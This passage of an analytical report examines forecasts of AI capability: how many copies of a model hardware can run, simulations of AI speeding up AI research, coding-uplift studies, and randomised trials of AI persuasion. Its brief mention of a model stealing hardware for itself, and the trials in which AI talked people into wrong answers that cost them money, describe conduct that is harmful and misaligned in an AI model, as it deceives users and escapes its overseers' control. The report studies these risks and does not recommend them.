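In these formulas, running copies this fast takes surprisingly little computing power because they assume that chips exchange data without delay. Dean's model has 250 layers. If each layer needs two exchanges, a speed of 230 tokens a second leaves less than 9 microseconds for each exchange, under a third of the delay that Epoch AI reports for current servers. Dean was relatively confident that such delays would not change his curves much. But unless networks improve a lot, AI 2027 probably overstates how many copies can run at that speed.

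### The training overhang

A company that has trained a model still has the hardware it used. Steinhardt's training overhang is the amount of work the model could do if the company spent the same computing power again on running it. He started with GPT-3:

- Training took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Producing one token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which is two operations for each of the model's 175 billion parameters.
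- The training budget would therefore pay for about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens.
- At 500 tokens a minute, day and night, that is about 3,400 years of human thought.

The overhang is large because learning from a token takes only about three times as much computing power as producing one. The computing power used to train a model can therefore produce about three tokens for every token the model was trained on, so the overhang grows with the amount of training data.

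To project this to 2030, Steinhardt combined two forecasts to estimate that a large training run would use 10²⁸ FLOP, about 33,000 times as much as GPT-3's. He then applied the Chinchilla scaling law, the finding that developers get the most from extra computing power by increasing model size and training data in equal proportion. Each then grows with the square root of computing power, or about 180-fold. By the same law, GPT-3 was four times too large for the computing power used to train it, so a well-proportioned model would gain another factor of four. Together, these factors give about 2.5 million years.

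He then adjusted for a possible shortage of data. If developers could use only high-quality human text, the overhang would grow 8-fold instead of 180-fold. If models wrote much of their own training data, which takes extra computation, it could grow 300-fold. His central estimate was 100-fold.

The published result is 1.8 million years, but the stated factors multiply to about 1.4 million (3,400 × 4 × 100). The last factor would have to be about 130 to give 1.8 million. The difference hardly matters, since both figures lie well inside his range of 0.4 to 10 million years.

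The size of the training run matters more. Epoch AI's later projection for 2030 is about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 19 times Steinhardt's figure. By the square-root rule, this would raise the overhang to almost 8 million years, near the top of his range.

These are years of uninterrupted thought. An employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 1.8 million years of thought equal about 8 million years of full-time work.

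### From years of work to copies

The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training run lasted, which Steinhardt assumed was at most 1.2 years. Hardware that can do 1.8 million years of work in 1.2 years can run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at five times human speed.

He also wrote that, at five times human speed, the model could finish all 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. On the training hardware, this is true only if the training run also took 2.4 months. The hardware supports fewer copies when each one runs faster, and using as much compute as the training run did takes as long as the training run. If training took 1.2 years, finishing the work in 2.4 months would require six times the hardware.

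His most dramatic figure, 360,000 years of work in three days at 125 times human speed, would take about 150 times the hardware of the training cluster, which could run only about 2,400 copies that fast. Anyone who uses these figures in a scenario to support a sudden burst of activity therefore has to explain where the extra chips come from.

A company might well buy or rent more chips. Steinhardt thought one with strong reasons to do so could run perhaps ten times as many copies as its training hardware allows. If the weights leaked, people around the world could run the model on their own machines. How much hardware a model could steal for itself is a question for the catastrophe scenarios.

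### Other ways to count copies

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation for GPT-4. He divided an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training by 115 days, and then by 10¹² FLOP per token, which gave 3 million tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second for each copy, OpenAI could have run about 300,000 copies. Over 115 days, those copies would have done about 95,000 years of work, or 113,000 if work is measured at Steinhardt's slightly slower rate. Steinhardt's guess for GPT-4 was 130,000, so the two methods agree well for an existing model.

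Forecasts for future models agree much less. *Counting AGIs*, an analysis from November 2024, compared five ways to estimate how many human-level AI systems a developer could run. The table gives its results for 2030, with a person taken as equal to 13.3 tokens a second:

| Method | Main assumption | Systems in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | The cost of a token grows as fast as the cost of training | 7,800 with GPT-3's ratio; 52,000 to 518,000 with GPT-4's |
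| Flat cost | A token costs no more to produce than GPT-4's did | 6.1 billion |
| Human brain | Each system needs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a common estimate for the brain | 22 million |
| Chip performance | About 100 million chips run a model 100 times GPT-4's size | 20 million, or 65 million if chips use their memory better |
| Quality adjustment | The AI needs more tokens than a person for the same work | One of the above, divided by 10 to 10,000 |

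The fixed-ratio and flat-cost methods give results that differ by a factor of almost 800,000, although they use the same year and the same human baseline. Nearly all of that gap comes from their different assumptions about the future cost of a token.

So far, the computation needed per token has stayed closer to flat. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs between 1 × 10¹¹ and 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and GPT-3, five years older, needed 3.5 × 10¹¹. Developers have limited this computation partly by building models that use only some of their weights for each token. But reasoning models use many more tokens on a task, so part of the computation is now counted in the quality adjustment.

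### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much human work OpenAI could get from the hardware then running its models. This hardware was equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI used the hardware's capacity and ChatGPT's message counts to estimate that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day.

To convert tokens into human-equivalent workers, one has to decide how many tokens a working day is worth, and the answer varies enormously with the method:

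| Method | What one worker needs | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day | 80 million |
| Measured tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens in an eight-hour day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Human brain | 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | About 100,000 |

The first method counts one GPT-5 token as equal to one token of human thought. The second uses METR's software tasks, where GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do work that takes a person an hour. Steinhardt estimates that a person thinks at roughly 30,000 tokens an hour, so GPT-5 used roughly 3 to 33 tokens for each human one.

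The brain method does not count tokens. It assumes that a worker needs as much computation as a brain, but GPT-5 needs only about 4 × 10¹² FLOP a second to produce text at the speed of human thought, about 200 times less. The method may be reasonable for a future system that can do everything a brain can, but it is a poor guide to a model that already does some tasks with far less computation.

Epoch AI combined the first two methods to get a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, which Epoch AI stressed are far from all the tasks in anyone's job. Epoch AI describes the brain estimate of 100,000 as about 500 times smaller than its own, but it is only 70 times smaller than 7 million.

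The measured-task method comes closest to giving a single best figure, because it compares finished work with finished work.

 It still rests on well-specified software tasks, though, and the number of tokens per hour of work could be very different in another occupation.

### Capacity in 2026

Computing power has grown quickly since that estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). Dean started from 460,000 at the end of 2024 and projected growth of 3.4 times a year for the leading company, which implies about 1.6 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

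About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving its products. If that was still true in December, the company had around 870,000 H100-equivalents for running models, 1.8 times the number used in the estimate of 7 million workers. With everything else unchanged, the estimate would rise to about 13 million.

The capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) reports that computing power grew only 2.6× over the same period. Running an agent depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, so a forecaster who counts only FLOP can miss much of the improvement.

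The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, currently limits how many of those chips manufacturers can make. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) therefore uses projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips could exist and how many agents they could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper bound of nearly 2 billion with cheap models.

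These figures cover the whole world's new chips, so they are not comparable with Steinhardt's 1.5 million copies on one company's training cluster. They also count running agents and don't measure how much human work each one replaces. The chips already have other uses, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that wanted millions of copies for its own project would have to take many of them away from paying customers.

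### Shared learning

All copies of a model have the same weights, so they can also share what they learn. During training, each copy processes different data and calculates how every weight should change to improve its performance. A central server averages these changes and applies the result to all the copies. Each copy then benefits from the data the others processed.

Steinhardt, who credits the argument to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, supposed that a million copies could learn this way at human speed. In one day they would gather a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years, which he rounded to 2,500.

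He thought a million copies was feasible for two reasons. The training hardware could run 1.5 million, as calculated above, and the users of a popular product could provide enough experience for a million copies. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023, and he guessed that they received about 50,000 person-days of text a day. Twenty times as much use would bring that to a million.

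Usage has since grown far beyond this. GPT-5's 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025 amount to about 26 million person-days by the same measure, or 72,000 years of text every day. If learning speed depended only on the volume of text, models would already be learning almost 30 times as fast as Steinhardt forecast for 2030.

Deployed models don't learn this way. Their weights normally stay fixed while they serve users, and the copies gain new skills when the developer trains and releases another version. Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5, a much longer interval than the one day between updates that Steinhardt described. But pooled learning is routine during training, when many copies attempt problems in parallel and the developer merges the results into one set of weights.

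Between releases, copies can share written information. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that new copies don't need years of education, because they can start with the same context and exchange code and experiment logs. A copy that reads another's notes gains information, but it must hold them in its own limited memory, and its underlying skills stay the same. Trammell expects future investment to bring continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights as it works.

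More experience also doesn't always produce much more learning. Steinhardt cited research suggesting that developers can average over more examples at once with little loss of learning efficiency, up to a certain number. Past that point, extra examples mostly repeat the same lesson, so a million conversations about similar homework questions may teach a model little more than a few thousand would. Models also seem to learn less than people do from a small amount of experience. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* cites an Epoch AI test with a complex board game, which the best human players mastered after five games. No AI that Epoch AI had evaluated ever mastered it, though the newest OpenAI model may not have been tested.

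### What more copies can't do

In late 2025, OpenAI was already producing about 13 billion tokens a minute. This was more than 17 times the output of GPT2030's 1.5 million copies, and slightly more than the 12 billion that AI 2027 projects for Agent-4, which surpasses every human at AI research in the scenario. GPT-5 clearly did not surpass them, so OpenAI reached the volume of text in these profiles years early without the abilities that were supposed to come with it. We can therefore learn little from the number of copies unless we also know what a single copy can do.

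If a model can't do a task at all, running it a million times may not help. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Two teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would, so extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, but Trammell expects that at any given time there will still be a limit to how many can work together productively.

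Some work has to happen in order. Suppose a project needs 1,000 days of human thought, of which 100 must come one after another, plus 20 days of waiting for experiments. The training hardware of GPT2030 could support either of these teams:

| Team | Sequential thought | Remaining thought | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 copies at 5× human speed | 20 days | Under a minute | 20 days | 40 days |
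| 2,400 copies at 125× human speed | 0.8 days | About 4 minutes | 20 days | 21 days |

The second team has a fifth of the throughput but finishes in about half the time. Doubling the number of copies would make almost no difference to either team. Once the copies are fast, experiments take up nearly all the remaining time, and more computing power shortens them only if they are computations.

Dean built this limit into his forecast, in which the leading company uses 35% of its computing power for experiments and only 6% to run AI researchers by the end of 2027. He kept the share for AI researchers low because running more of them would leave too little computing power for their experiments.

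Human checking can be an even tighter limit. If the "several human-equivalent days" that GPT2030 can work alone are three eight-hour days, a copy at five times human speed needs a check every 4.8 hours, and 300,000 copies need 1.5 million checks a day. At ten minutes each, these checks would require more than 30,000 full-time reviewers. The operator could avoid most of this work where a program can do the checking, as with a formal proof or an attempt to break into a computer, so extra copies add the most in those fields.

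## Simulation models: AI that speeds up AI research

AI research consists largely of writing and running code, so it is one of the fields where large numbers of fast copies of a model could help most. Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to run and write up machine-learning experiments by itself, while people chose the experiments and judged the results. Kokotajlo replied in a comment that if GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, a weaker model in 2027 would already speed it up substantially, so a system with GPT2030's abilities would arrive before 2030.

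Suppose the profile needs seven years of research at the 2023 pace, and AI help doubles the pace after the first three. The remaining four years of research then take two, so the system arrives in mid-2028 instead of mid-2030. If better models keep raising the pace, it arrives even sooner. To say how much sooner, a forecaster has to estimate how much each generation of AI speeds up research and how much research the next generation takes. Simulation models combine these estimates to produce dates.

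### The speed-ups in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, expressed AI's contribution as a progress multiplier. If the multiplier is 5, a company improves its software as much in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it. Software here means algorithms and training data, so the multiplier leaves out gains from buying more chips. They attached a multiplier to each of four milestones:

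| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Human research needed to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the company's best engineer, 30 times faster, with 30 copies for every human researcher | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of none) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, at the same speed and in the same numbers | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
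| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

Dividing the years of human research by the multiplier gives the calendar time. Nineteen years of research would take nine months at 25 times the normal pace and less than a month at 250 times. The simulation raised the multiplier gradually from 25 to 250, and its median dates for the two milestones were four months apart. The research times are guesses, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave them very wide ranges. Their 80% interval for the 19-year estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

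The multiplier for a superhuman coder is low compared with its coding speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that such a system would make coding about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. If coding takes up a fraction s of research time, making it 100 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/100).

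This factor is about 2 if coding takes half the time and 5 if it takes about 80%. A multiplier of 5 is therefore plausible only if coding takes up that much of the work or if faster coding also changes how researchers work, for example by letting them choose projects that need more code and less waiting.

### How the AI Futures Model works

AI Futures (2025), the group behind AI 2027, later replaced these calculations with a single simulation called the AI Futures Model. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms let a company train an equally good model with half the computing power, its effective compute has doubled. The simulation repeats four steps:

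1. Human researchers, AI systems and computing power for experiments together produce research.
2. The research makes software more efficient, and the company also buys more chips. Both raise effective compute.
3. With more effective compute, the company trains AI that can do a larger share of the coding. The new AI also has better "research taste", which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
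4. This AI adds to the research effort in the next round.

Two things hold the process back. Ideas become harder to find, so each gain in efficiency takes more research than the one before. The company also has limited computing power for experiments, so additional help with coding makes less and less difference.

AI Futures tracks several milestones, including:

- **Automated Coder:** the company would rather lose its human software engineers than AI help with coding. In the simulation, this means that AI using 5% of the company's computing power gets as much coding done as the human engineers would without any AI.
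- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** an Automated Coder that also has the research taste of the best human researcher, so it can take over AI research completely.
- **Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With three months' preparation and a large technology company's resources, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs that exist in the United States today.
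- **Artificial superintelligence:** AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Once AI does all the research, the pace depends mainly on research taste. To isolate its effect, AI Futures imagines that only taste improves, with no new chips, and calculates b, the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. In the AI 2027 model, b was about 0.7, so an unlimited number of doublings would take only 3.3 times as long as the first (1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3). In the newer model, the median b is about 1.2, so the tenth doubling takes about five times as long as the first. But the uncertainty is large. With Lifland's estimates, b is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%.

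### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the simulation requires an estimate of the effective compute needed to build one. The first version based this estimate on METR's time horizon. This requires a judgement about which horizon would be long enough, and Kokotajlo wondered whether the answer was a month or 100 years. The assumed shape of the trend matters just as much. When he changed only the trend, from faster than exponential to exponential, the predicted date moved five years later, to 2034. With the shorter doubling time of recent models, about four months, even the exponential trend gave 2030.

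New data can also change the result a lot. In AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published the model.

In its mid-2026 update, AI Futures added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecaster then guesses what a company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

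AI Futures prefers the other alternative, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but forecasters disagree less about how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and the result depends less on whether growth is exponential or faster.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. AI Futures acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, though Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

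### The uplift calculation

The simplified model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1x means no speed-up. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x now, 20x for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The time needed is therefore

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.2 = 21 months.

Counting from mid-2026, that is spring 2028. The result changes as follows with other starting points and doubling times:

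| Uplift now | Doublings needed to reach 20x | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 23 months | 33 months | 66 months |
| 2x | 4.2 | 15 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 4x | 2.7 | 9 months | 13 months | 27 months |

The required uplift matters less. It is 32x in the full simulation's median case, which adds 0.7 doublings, or less than four months at Kokotajlo's pace.

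A reader of the update objected that even if AI makes human engineers faster, a company may still need them. If AI could never take over the last 5% of the work, and people did that part no faster than before, uplift could not exceed 20x however good the AI became at the rest. The full simulation avoids this limit by assuming that the share of coding AI can do follows an S-curve with a ceiling above 100%, so it reaches 100% at a definite date. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, people would always remain better at some tasks, which AI Futures considers unrealistic.

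### How large is coding uplift?

The lowest estimates come from METR's experiments. Developers list tasks from their own open-source projects, and each task is randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Returning developers needed 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4% less. These figures correspond to uplifts of 1.2x and 1.04x, although both confidence intervals include no effect.

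METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. The results are also for tools from late 2025, which are far behind those of late 2026.

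Anthropic's staff surveys give much higher figures. In September 2025, the median answer among 30 of the heaviest users of its coding tool was 1.25x. In another survey in April 2026, the geometric mean was 4x. Uplift minus 1 had grown 12-fold in seven months, doubling about every two months. AI Futures lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the April survey was about Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

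If employees always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor, their answers give the wrong level but the right doubling time. Differences between the surveys weaken that defence, because they used different groups of people and different kinds of average. METR (2026) also criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

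People can work faster with AI without achieving much more. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, even though the display adds little to the project. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the early-2025 experiment had overestimated the benefit by 40 percentage points.

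On one of the value questions, respondents' median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and an expected 2.5x for March 2027. If we treat these as coding uplift, the past year's growth implies a doubling time of about 7 months and an Automated Coder in the summer of 2028. The growth respondents expected over the next year implies a doubling time of about 20 months and an Automated Coder in 2033.

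The amount of code a company produces can be even more misleading. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the large rise in code output Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026 is compatible with a much smaller gain in research. When code is easier to produce, engineers write more of it, including code to test ideas that turn out not to work.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

A faster pace of progress across a whole company would be more direct evidence of the feedback. After an 11-week investigation with access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main calculation gave a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was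 confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed 80% of it to AI.

If 80% of the increase comes from AI, AI has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. Since coding is only part of research, coding uplift at Anthropic must be higher, unless AI also helps considerably with the rest. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x may therefore be too low for Anthropic. But the factor of 1.9, which applies to well-specified tasks, drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

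Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower. In August 2026, it described the boost that AI gave its research as considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same document. The difference matters because companies use such estimates to decide whether a model has reached a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

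### Can research speed up a thousandfold?

Limits on experiments are a more serious problem for the later milestones. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* works out what a 2,500-fold speed-up might require. AI could choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each one, avoid bugs that would otherwise waste half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. These gains multiply to 2,500, but any one of them would be a remarkable achievement.

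AI Futures accepts part of this objection. Labour had been the only input to software progress in the AI 2027 model, and adding computing power for experiments delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about a year. Lifland replies that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer large experiments. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. METR's finding is useful evidence about the first few doublings of research speed, but a company could still run into limits after those doublings and long before a 2,000-fold speedup.

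### Guessed parameters and errors in the model

Some of the AI Futures Model's parameters are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. AI Futures defends the model as a way to make its reasoning explicit, and lets readers change the values on a public website. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reached broadly similar conclusions with a much simpler version, so the forecast doesn't depend on the finer details. The simpler model was most sensitive to how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how slowly automation rises with effective compute, both of which are difficult to measure.

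Mistakes in a model's structure can affect its forecast as much as the parameter values. With Lifland's median estimates, the AI 2027 model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the December 2025 version put it in December 2031. New parameter estimates, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the addition of experiment compute each account for about one of the five years. The other two come from a smaller speed-up in research before the milestone. The old model rested on the wrong assumption that a constant twofold boost to research would double the rate of progress forever, and a programming error also made the early boosts too large.

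AI Futures considers the new model better tested, though Lifland still adds time to the model's forecasts to allow for unknown errors. The mid-2026 update corrected another omission by accounting for the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from most new algorithms. This change made the fastest jumps from Automated Coder to superintelligence less likely.

### A slower forecast from the same starting point

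FutureSearch, a forecasting group, studied the AI 2027 models before publication and adapted them to make its own forecast. Its median date for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2032, later than the medians of the AI 2027 authors who took part. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* attributes the difference to research bottlenecks, commercial incentives that distract AI companies, and government intervention. In April 2026, after Anthropic released its findings on Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, the update's author brought the date forward to 2031.

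The groups' dates differ partly because they are forecasting different milestones. A superhuman coder has to be much faster and cheaper than human engineers, which makes it somewhat harder to reach than an Automated Coder. Since mid-2026, AI Futures has also stated that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. FutureSearch gives such action as one reason it expects a later date.

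## Randomised experiments: persuasion

Simulation models estimate when more capable AI will arrive, but not how well it could change people's minds. Researchers can measure that directly by having an AI try to persuade some people and comparing them with others it didn't try to persuade. Steinhardt argued from practice, not from such measurements, when he forecast that GPT2030 might be a superhuman manipulator.

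### The argument from practice

Steinhardt compared models with con artists by how much practice they get. A con artist has practised on hundreds of victims, whereas a model that talks with a million people at once accumulates 114 years of conversation every hour, and its copies can pool what they learn. He thought a model could use the resulting skill to manipulate people in private conversation or to write news articles that sway public opinion.

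Unlike his forecasts for programming and mathematics, this one was not based on a trend. It also assumes that the model gets feedback on which attempts worked. A con artist knows whether the victim paid, but a chatbot seldom gets feedback on whether a user later voted differently. The forecast further assumes that skill keeps growing with practice instead of levelling off after the first few thousand conversations.

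### How a trial measures persuasion

In a typical trial, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them either to an AI with instructions to change their mind or to a control group, which chats about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group.

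In trials that average people's ratings, an effect of 10 percentage points means that the average is, say, 60 instead of 50. Everyone may have moved a little, so the effect doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. Some trials count the people who support a policy, and in those an effect of 10 points means ten more supporters in every hundred.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments of the first kind with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points. They estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

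### AI against human persuaders

To tell whether AI is superhuman at persuasion, researchers also need human persuaders to compare it with. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024) had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, the odds that those opponents would agree with it more afterwards were 82% higher than in debates between two people. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

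In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers more for correct answers and paid human persuaders more when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had been assigned to argue for, which was often wrong. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 68% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 60% of the time with a human. When that answer was wrong, they chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. Some people would have made the same mistakes alone, but the 11-point gap shows that the AI was better at talking people into choices that cost them money.

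These human persuaders were ordinary members of the public. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger ones, with prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and researched them in advance.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
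|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 amateurs | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 amateurs and debaters did better than the AI's average. The results are also relevant to the argument from practice, because thousands of extra conversations seem to add little, at least for people. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over a career, yet the canvassers did no better than talented amateurs with about 13 practice conversations. However, the canvassers' experience was in fundraising, not in arguing about policy. The debaters spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them and gained about one point, which could be due to chance.

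AI also does better than some conventional campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper college tuition rose by 20 percentage points after a conversation with an AI, compared with 13.5 after a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, so part of the AI's advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

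### What makes a model more persuasive

To project these results to 2030, a forecaster has to know what produces them. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared several possible causes:

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
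| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The first row allows a rough extrapolation. The largest model tested, Grok-3, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI projects about 400 times as much for 2030, which is 2.6 tenfold increases and would add about 4 points. That would make AI more persuasive, but not overwhelmingly so. Even 4 points may be too high, because among models that companies had tuned with their own methods, the estimated gain per tenfold increase was only 0.3 points, and the true gain may have been zero.

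Training for persuasion comes closest to testing Steinhardt's argument. The researchers trained one model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the predicting model picked one. This made a small open model about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o, but it did little for models that were already persuasive. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no detectable gain.

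At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations come to about 8,400 hours. A model with a million simultaneous users would gather that much conversation in 30 seconds, so the experiment tested only a tiny fraction of the practice Steinhardt had in mind. Its method also only chose among replies the model could already write, and one that taught the model new approaches might achieve more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the 2026 trials, withholds most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their results to train a persuasive model.

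Personalisation mattered much less than Salvi and colleagues' result had suggested. Their estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 26% to 161%, and personalisation never added more than one point in the much larger 2025 experiments. Those experiments gave models a person's initial opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, demographic details, but did not test what a model might do with months of private conversations.

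### Information and its limits

Most of the AI's advantage over experts seems to come from how much it can write. In the 2026 trials, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

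This suggests that GPT2030's extra speed would let it talk with more people but would add little to any one conversation. The AI was already giving each person about 1,900 words to read, which takes more than six minutes at 300 words a minute, and conversations in the trial typically lasted 14 minutes. Twice as much text would fill nearly all of that time. If the number of claims explains the whole 4.2-point difference between the limited and unlimited AI, each doubling of claims adds about 2.6 points.

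The findings on information are mixed. Chen, Kalla and Le found that the same instruction to argue with facts raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 to 20 points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled comparisons of AI with human persuaders, also found large differences between studies and attributed much of the variation to context. A forecaster can't assume a method that works for one model will work for its successors.

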